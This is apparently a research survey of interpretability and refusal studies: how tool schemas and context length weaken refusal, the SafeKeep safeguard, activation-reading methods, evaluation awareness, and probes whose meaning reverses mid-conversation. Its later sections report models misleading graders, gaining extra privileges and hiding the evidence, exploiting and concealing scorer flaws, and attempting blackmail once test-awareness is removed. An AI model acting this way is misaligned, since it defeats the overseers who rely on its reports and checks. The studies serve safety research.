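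Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of an agent's context weakens refusal in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 400 harmful requests from an existing tool-use dataset into a benign one, keeping the same scenario and tools and changing as little as possible. They then presented every request, harmful and benign, in two versions. The chatbot version contained the tested model's default system prompt and the request. The agent version added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and specifications of the available tools.

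Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 per cent of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 per cent of the same requests as an agent.

To see what had changed internally, Pan and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 70 per cent of the pairs in chatbot form and used it to score the remaining requests. The scores separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chatbot form, but only 0.740 in agent form. A new direction computed from agent inputs reached 0.834, recovering half of the loss. This suggests both that the old direction worked less well in the agent context and that harmful and benign requests had become harder to separate.

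They then added the parts of the agent context one at a time, keeping the chatbot-derived direction fixed, and ran three further controls. The AUROC values for their three models were:

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With tool-use instructions as well | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
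| With tool specifications as well (full agent) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chatbot lengthened to match the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full agent, specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent, specifications in made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications caused the largest single drop in every model. The paper's average of 0.136 is the total drop from the original chatbot input, so it includes the effects of the other two parts, which were added earlier. Measured from the previous step, when the tool-use instructions were added, the drop averages about 0.10.

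Tool specifications make a prompt longer, and length alone might weaken the separation. The length-matched control tests this by adding harmless role descriptions to the chatbot input until it is about as long as the agent input. For Llama, this lowered the AUROC only from 0.927 to 0.916, about 6 per cent of the full drop. For Qwen, it accounted for about 30 per cent, so length may explain some of the drop in some models, though not most of it.

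The remaining controls separate the effect of what the tool specifications say from the effect of how they are written. Agents usually receive these specifications as schemas in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with nested fields, braces and a declared type for each input. Pan and colleagues rewrote the schemas as plain text containing the same information. For example, a weather tool became a line with its name and inputs, followed by a short description of each. This raised Llama's AUROC from 0.740 to 0.885, almost its level before the specifications were added. Mistral's AUROC recovered fully, and Qwen's recovered mostly.

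They also did the reverse, keeping the schema format but replacing the meaningful words with pronounceable nonsense of similar length. This helped very little, and in Qwen the AUROC fell slightly. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the format of the tool specifications causes most of the drop in AUROC. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may have taught models to associate schemas with taking action, but they did not test this.

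### Testing the format effect causally

The next step was to find out whether the change in activations affects behaviour. For harmful requests, Pan and colleagues defined a "Schema Direction" from Llama's activations at the last prompt token:

Schema Direction = mean of (activation with schemas − activation with plain-text specifications)

For harmful requests, this direction had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction at every layer, so schemas moved these requests away from refusal. For benign requests, the similarity was negative in early layers but positive in later ones. The effect was still visible at the first generated token, where schemas brought the scores of harmful requests closer to those of benign ones.

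Subtracting the Schema Direction while the model ran, with the prompt unchanged, restored refusals as expected, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Without steering, the model refused 5 per cent of harmful requests in this test and made a valid harmful tool call for the other 95 per cent. At a strength of 4, refusals rose to 47.5 per cent, harmful calls fell to 45 per cent, and the remaining output was invalid. At a strength of 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but 77.5 per cent of the output was invalid, and at 12 all of the output was invalid.

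This shows that subtracting the Schema Direction from activations can increase refusals. It is weaker evidence that schemas normally reduce refusals by shifting activations along that direction. The Schema Direction points partly away from refusal, so subtracting it also adds some of the refusal direction, which could increase refusals regardless of what had reduced them. The test also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.

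Pan and colleagues used the finding to design a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before an agent acts, its underlying model reads the request with the tool specifications in plain text and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If it judges the request safe, the normal agent receives the request with the original schemas. Otherwise, the system blocks the tools and begins a refusal, which the model completes. SafeKeep needs an extra model call but no retraining or access to activations.

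In tests of four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools and matched benign tasks, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on harmful tasks from 23.8 to 70.6 per cent. Overall accuracy also rose, from 60.9 to 79.6 per cent, so the system was not simply refusing everything. On a separate benchmark, where tool outputs contained malicious instructions, SafeKeep reduced the attacks' success rate from 25.6 to 2.5 per cent.

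A version of the safeguard that made the same safety judgement but kept the schemas had an average refusal rate of 45.0 per cent. The effect of using plain text instead varied greatly between models. It raised refusals from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 70.5 to 79.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful requests with schemas than with plain text (66.4 per cent against 57.4), although with schemas it handled fewer requests correctly overall. The format effect may therefore be much weaker in some commercial models than in the small open models where Pan and colleagues measured it.

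### Is the information about harm still there?

An AUROC of 0.740 cannot by itself explain a refusal rate of 3 per cent, because AUROC depends only on how the requests' scores are ranked. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but fewer requests might reach the threshold at which the model refuses. The threshold might also rise while the scores stay the same.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on AgentHarm requests, first as plain conversation and then with tools. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1 to 9.6 per cent, the largest drop of the eight, while Gemma-4-12B's fell by only 15.5 percentage points.

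The team also tested an intermediate condition that showed the model the tools but told it to answer in ordinary prose. Llama's refusal rate fell to 55.1 per cent even without a system-prompt instruction to call tools. Across the eight models, showing the tools accounted for 23 to 62 per cent of the total drop. An agent-style system prompt without tools had little consistent effect, which fits the small effect of role descriptions in Pan and colleagues' tests.

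A harm direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from benign requests in the tool setting, with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.947 on conversations and 0.809 on tool inputs, and a direction computed from the tool inputs scored 0.892. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with different requests, though they emphasise how much of the separation is lost, while Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise how much remains.

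Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests with the same projection onto the harm direction. In conversation, the model refused many requests even when the projection was low, but with tools it refused only when the projection was much higher. The difference was greatest among the third of requests with the lowest projections. This suggests that tools mainly change how the model acts on its recognition of harm.

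The threshold comparison assumes that equal projections represent equal degrees of harm in conversation and tool use. This is uncertain because the harm directions computed separately for the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. Refusals were also counted differently, with another model judging the conversational replies and software checking for particular calls in the tool conditions. The study did not cover models with extended reasoning, and it is still unclear which stage of training produces the gap.

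Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched requests with and without tools to test how much of the gap in refusals the refusal direction explains. The models made unsafe tool calls on 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. The projection onto the refusal direction fell in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86).

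They then patched the projection back to its chat value. This removed only 13 to 34 per cent of unsafe calls in four models, which suggests that the weaker signal is not the whole cause. It removed 90 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, but that model had made few unsafe calls to begin with, and the drop came almost entirely from the model no longer calling tools. At least 80 per cent of the calls that the patched models still made were unsafe. The direction seems to influence whether a model calls tools more than how safely it uses them.

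The same study reproduced the 2024 finding only in part. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often. This may be due as much to the choice of layer as to the models. Arditi and colleagues picked their layer by its effect on behaviour, while Gupta and colleagues picked the one with the largest difference between the means, which was always near the top of the range they searched. Only one of the five directions at those layers passed the earlier paper's check for side effects on harmless prompts.

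Multiple-choice formats, like schemas, can lower the refusal signal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a multiple-choice test, with and without the answer options. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused without the options, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12. In multiple-choice form it fell to about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts, and the model almost never refused. The instruction to answer with a letter was decisive, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. The effect was much weaker and noisier in Qwen3-8B.

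For both tool schemas and multiple-choice questions, the expected output is short and structured, with no natural place for a refusal. It is unknown whether they weaken refusal through the same internal mechanism, since no study covered here compares them in the same model.

### Refusal under 200,000 tokens of padding

All these experiments use fairly short contexts, whereas real agents accumulate long ones. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested the effect of context length on four models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast) by adding padding to AgentHarm tasks. The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with one run of 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. It consisted of random tokens, unrelated fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks, and came before or after the real task.

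With random tokens after the task, refusal rates moved in different directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 per cent at 200,000 tokens, then less again at 800,000.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 per cent and fell. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10 per cent, but its results section describes it as half the starting rate.
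- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less up to 50,000 tokens, then more as the padding approached its limit of 128,000.
- GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate that did not fall with padding.

These results don't show that length made GPT-4.1-nano safer and Grok 4 Fast less safe, because both models were also losing the ability to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on benign tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that has lost track of its task among random tokens may apologise and say it can't help, and a judge that sees only the reply may count this as a refusal. A model can also fail to carry out a harmful request without refusing it, by producing nonsense.

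Hadeliya and colleagues themselves doubt that safety training caused all the added refusals, and they question refusal rate as a safety metric when the cause of a refusal is unknown. Safety filters run by the companies hosting the models may also have contributed. In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after it had started work, when it might already have called tools or gathered information.

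Comparing knowledge-based and safety-based refusals is one way to investigate why GPT-4.1-nano refused more often. If the extra refusals came from confusion, the model's late-layer activations should be closer to those for questions it cannot answer than to those for requests it should not fulfil. Outside researchers cannot check this in GPT-4.1-nano, but they could look for the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

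The padding results are compatible with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that format matters more than length, because the two studies measure different things. To control for length, Pan and colleagues add coherent role descriptions to a chatbot prompt until it is about as long as one with a tool listing, then measure how well a direction separates harmful from benign requests. Hadeliya and colleagues add up to 200,000 tokens, often random text, to prompts that already include tools, and count refusals. They have no chatbot condition, and the two studies use different models in these tests.

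The length control rules out length as the main cause of the drop in Llama at ordinary agent-prompt lengths, but it is little guide to a session of 100,000 tokens. The padding experiment shows that refusal rates can change greatly at such lengths, but it doesn't identify the internal change responsible. Neither study varies format and length together, so it is also unknown whether plain-text tool specifications would still help in sessions that long.

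## What do methods that put activations into words reveal about how a model reads its situation?

Tool schemas can change how a model responds to a harmful request, and the model's reading of its situation may also change the response. Developers test aligned models in invented scenarios before release, and a model that recognises such a scenario may behave better there than in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is easy to notice when the model's output mentions it, but a model could also represent its context as a test when its output doesn't mention one.

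A probe can test only for something researchers already suspect. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations into words, so they can reveal things nobody thought to look for.

### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of networks that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and describes that activation in up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this description and is trained to reproduce the activation from it.

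Untrained copies produce nonsense because a language model doesn't normally receive middle-layer activations as input. Training therefore starts with guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5 about what a language model would be "thinking about" where each of a set of short texts ends. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the guesses. The two networks are then trained together. The verbaliser samples descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructed activation is closer to the original, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages large changes in the wording.

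The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The imitation stage typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions are most persuasive when other evidence supports them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that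 paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

In another case, researchers set up a calculator tool to return 492 when the answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool, and attribution graphs supported this. References to deception appeared only at the point where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not think it had planned to deceive.

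### What an activation disposes the model to say

The second method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to an activation at one layer and involves no written descriptions (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at that position and later ones. A Jacobian is the table of how much each final number changes per unit change in each earlier number.

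In any one text, this table mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever the concept happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues isolate the general tendency by averaging the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix, J, for each layer, which converts an activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

token scores = U × norm(J × activation)

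U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, and norm is its usual rescaling step. Suppose one unit of a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.6 in one text, 0.2 in another and 0.1 in a third. The average is 0.3, so an activation with 4 units of that direction adds 1.2 to the score, ignoring the rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens name the concepts that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to mention, now or later.

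Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next token. In the layers between, the lens can list concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In one example, a user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and the pain "is gone". At the word "is", the top readouts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 include "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. The pretrained version gives words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Post-training seems to make the model assess a user's situation from the assistant's point of view while it is still reading the message.

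The readouts also depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line widths, it broke the lines at about the right place, but character counts were almost absent from the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at many positions in the same text. The model used the count in both cases, so a concept's absence from the lens does not show that the model lacks the information.

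### The global workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these word-like representations have a special role, which they describe using the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work largely separately, and information becomes available for report and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. Their claim about language models is functional, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

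The lens has a direction for each token. The "J-space" part of an activation is the part that a sum of a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, can reproduce. This part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, so most of what a model represents lies outside it.

If the J-space is a workspace, changing a concept there should change the model's reasoning as well as its words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of its activations, it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

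The team also tested whether these swaps work equally well with parts of the activation outside the J-space. They found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part, which carried only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the team also held the concept's J-space values fixed. This result is the strongest evidence for the claim because the definition of the lens does not guarantee it. A link between the J-space and what the model reports is less surprising, since the lens is built from effects on output.

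A workspace should also serve many tasks, but not all. Swapping "France" for "China" changed answers about the capital, language and continent together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, swaps at normal strength succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers.

In another test, the team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. Under the heaviest version, performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification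 barely dropped.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe several close similarities between Claude and the human workspace. Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions, so their review was not fully independent. The resemblance is incomplete because the brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops, while information passes through a language model's layers only once for each token.

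The J-space holds little at a time. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readout from all the middle layers combined included only about six of the words read so far at any point. In lists grouped by category, a new category displaced the old one within a few words. The model can still retrieve earlier words through attention, so the readout doesn't measure its memory. In a long conversation, a concept prominent in one turn may be missing from the readout in the next while still affecting later replies.

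### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and a grader model checked whether the NLA's description of each token referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

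Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000 would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, so the results on evaluations need to be compared with those from real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from coding sessions inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluation sets, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being in a test.

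Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its context as a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measured rate was equal or lower in all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

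Gurnee and colleagues repeated these tests with the J-lens. Their score compares how strongly an activation favours the words "fictional" and "simulation" with how strongly it favours 100 unrelated words. The score rose and fell with steering in all six evaluations, and the more realistic prompts lowered it in all eleven, eight of them significantly. At the starts of assistant turns, it separated positions the NLA had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853. This is a useful check because the J-lens does not learn from Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. But the NLA had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions, so any score threshold that found most of them would also select many more unflagged positions.

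The percentages work best for comparing evaluations. A rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested, or that it detects one in five tests.

### Does evaluation awareness change behaviour?

The most direct test uses a scenario in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Evaluators check whether the assistant resorts to blackmail. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

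Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words of this last kind from the middle layers at every position, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With the directions removed, the model called the scenario a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, although it still declined to blackmail in most of these runs, often on ethical grounds.

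This is good evidence that evaluation awareness can affect behaviour, but it comes from one scenario, and the experiment did not test whether removing equally strong unrelated directions would have had the same effect. The model also usually stated its suspicion in this scenario, so the experiment does not show how much awareness affects behaviour in the seven evaluations where Opus 4.6 never mentioned it.

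Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which reports tests done before release, describes an audit that steered the model against evaluation awareness in nine alignment evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-analysed the transcripts and found almost no awareness in six of the evaluations, even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering produced less awareness, both stated and unstated. This supports the NLA measurement, but the re-analysis does not address whether the model behaved worse.

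Later audits found models representing a grader instead of a test scenario. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one and set a variable to indicate that it had not. According to the NLA descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports two more cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions mentioned a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's output. An early version of Mythos Preview used an exploit to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence, according to the descriptions in an attempt to avoid detection.

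Those cases involved only reading activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also intervened in a toy version. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model at a single token using the difference between the two reconstructed activations. The model then chose odd numbers much more often than without steering, and more often than when steered with a random direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

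### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

An NLA's training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover an activation, whether or not the descriptions are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction therefore tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can lead to exactly one book without describing its contents.

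*How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that this can happen in practice, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment replaced Claude's initial guesses with entirely implausible ones before the joint training. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Smaller changes, such as adding irrelevant statements to the guesses, had less effect. An ordinary NLA's statements may therefore sound believable in large part because of Claude's guesses, and a high FVE does not show that the statements are true.

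*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out a similar gap in a closely related method by Chalnev. That method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs produced false claims about the preceding text at a substantial rate, which changed little during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy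 to use for checking individual claims.

All these checks compare the description with the text. A claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked this way, so the error rate for the most important kind of statement is unknown. Models trained to keep a known secret partly solve this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a particular word. Descriptions of the difference between each altered model's activations and those of its original revealed the word in most cases.

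Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could discover the model's motive without access to the training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably. NLAs trained at a later layer showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

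The J-lens can leave out a great deal, though it cannot invent sentences. It lists single tokens, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and it doesn't show how the listed concepts relate. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. In the Russian case, it showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". That could mean the NLA's early references were invented, but the model replied in Russian after the change to "champagne", which makes it more likely that the lens missed something.

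### Reading a long transcript

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sampling makes rare signals easy to miss. If evaluation awareness were readable at 1 per cent of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. A similar problem arose in the blackmail scenario, where responses ran to thousands of tokens and the NLA descriptions showed evaluation awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. Sampling was not the only cause, since even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion often gave no sign of it.

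Reading every turn with the J-lens takes much less compute, because it needs one matrix multiplication per layer. But the matrices come from 128-token texts. The lens changed little when the researchers varied the number and kind of texts, but these tests did not vary text length. An activation 50,000 tokens into an agent session may affect the output differently from how activations in such short texts do on average. The lens would also give misleading readings if a direction's meaning changed during the conversation.

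The longest transcripts with a stated length are 12 conversations of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in which the assistant, written by another model, gradually departs from its usual character. When Sonnet 4.5 processed them, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly among the words read from its activations at the markers that open the assistant's turns. These words did not rank highly in conversations where the model kept its default character.

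Researchers have less often tracked how these readings change over a transcript. In five transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked references to the language the model eventually replied in, and found them well before the model switched to it. For evaluation awareness, both teams pooled positions from different points in their transcripts, so we don't know whether a model that recognises a test in the first turn still represents it as a test forty turns later.

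## Does an internal direction keep its meaning over a conversation?

Researchers have rarely tracked evaluation awareness from turn to turn, but they have tracked factuality. The main evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that their factuality direction came to score wrong answers above correct ones over the course of a conversation, on questions about the conversation's subject.

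### The margin score

A language model wrote the yes/no questions for these experiments, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. Without these reversed versions, a probe might seem to detect truth when it had only learned to tell "Yes" from "No". The researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand. Generic questions, about basic science or what kind of system the model is, should have the same answer in any context. Topic questions are about the subject of one conversation, for example "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

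Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations for both answers to each question in Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model. They then trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. A logistic regression is a linear probe whose score converts into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent probability that the answer is factual, +3 means about 95 per cent, and −2 means about 12 per cent.

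The margin score measures how well the probe separates the two answers to each question:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

Suppose the factual answer to one question scores +3 at the start of a conversation and the non-factual answer scores −2. That question contributes 3 − (−2) = 5 to the margin. Ten turns later the factual answer scores −1 and the non-factual answer +2, so the contribution is −1 − 2 = −3. A strongly negative margin means the probe still separates the answers but with their order reversed, whereas a margin near zero would mean it no longer separated them.

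The margin stays the same when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If the scores of the true and false answers fell from +3 and −2 to −1 and −6, the margin would still be 5, but a probe with its threshold at zero would now label the true answer false. This happened to some extent in a conversation about consciousness, where the scores of all answers moved towards "non-factual" in addition to the reversal.

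### Opposite day

The first experiment used a three-turn script. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the next two turns give examples, such as the assistant confirming that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The researchers tested the probe on science questions that were not in its training data. Before the script, the direction separated true and false answers cleanly. After the first turn the separation was much weaker, and over the next two turns it reversed. A direction fitted the same way to ethics questions also reversed.

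One possible explanation is that the probe never measured factuality. Post-training rewards factual answers, so in ordinary prompts the true answer is also the one the assistant is supposed to give, and the probe could have learned either property. On opposite day, the assistant is supposed to give the false answer, so the two properties no longer coincide.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and refitted the direction. They still labelled the answers by what is actually true, so the new direction had to rank true answers above false ones whether or not the script had told the model to invert its answers. They used this direction in the conversations that followed, although the original one gave similar results there.

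### Consciousness and chakras

Two conversations that Gemma did not write were replayed to it. One, published in earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions became negative. The topic margin also became negative when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation live.

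Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly in each context:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
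| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakras conversation, accuracy on balanced yes/no questions was 0 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Gemma was consistently giving the answers that the assistant in the transcript would give. The conversation also affected results on questions about what kind of system the model is, as might be expected, since the assistant had called itself a god.

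The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because few people would dispute the correct answers about chakras. Scoring the consciousness questions requires treating "No" as the factual answer to whether the model has experiences, and some philosophers would disagree with that.

The choice of layer could have made the generic questions look more stable than they are, because the researchers picked a layer where the probe worked on generic questions both in short prompts and in the conversations. However, the topic questions scored below the generic ones at every layer examined from about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first becomes readable.

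### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another transcript, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin for consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The earlier arguments remained in the context, so steadily accumulating evidence for one side cannot explain the swings.

A reversal can also be partly undone. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the scripted assistant criticises them. The topic margin then moved considerably back towards the correct answers but stayed below the level that would indicate a better-than-chance result. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

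Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. In each case, a user asked for a science fiction story and the assistant replied with one. A story about a civilisation living inside the Sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The unusual claims appear in the assistant's turn in both the stories and the conversations, so their position in the chat template cannot explain the difference. But the assistant asserts the claims as its own in the conversations, while in the stories it describes what happens to characters. The conversations also have more turns, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of fiction.

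### Other models and another way to find the direction

The reversals were somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and the 4B model showed little change. Size itself may not be the cause, because the smallest model is also worse at using its context. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversals for both factuality and ethics, though with more noise. The researchers could not test it on the longer conversations, because it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, which left no reliable separation to reverse. The evidence for reversal over a natural conversation therefore comes from one model family.

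Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction without truth labels by requiring the scores of "Yes" and "No" to be consistent with each other. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of the generic test questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance on topic questions, and sometimes on generic questions too, so avoiding labels did not make the direction more stable.

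### Steering in the wrong direction

The probe reads an activation after the answer is in the context, so changing that activation cannot change the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction for steering, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". In an empty prompt, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, adding it pushed Gemma's answers the same way before and after the conversation.

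A developer who checked the intervention only in the consciousness conversation would have concluded that it was safe to use in long contexts.

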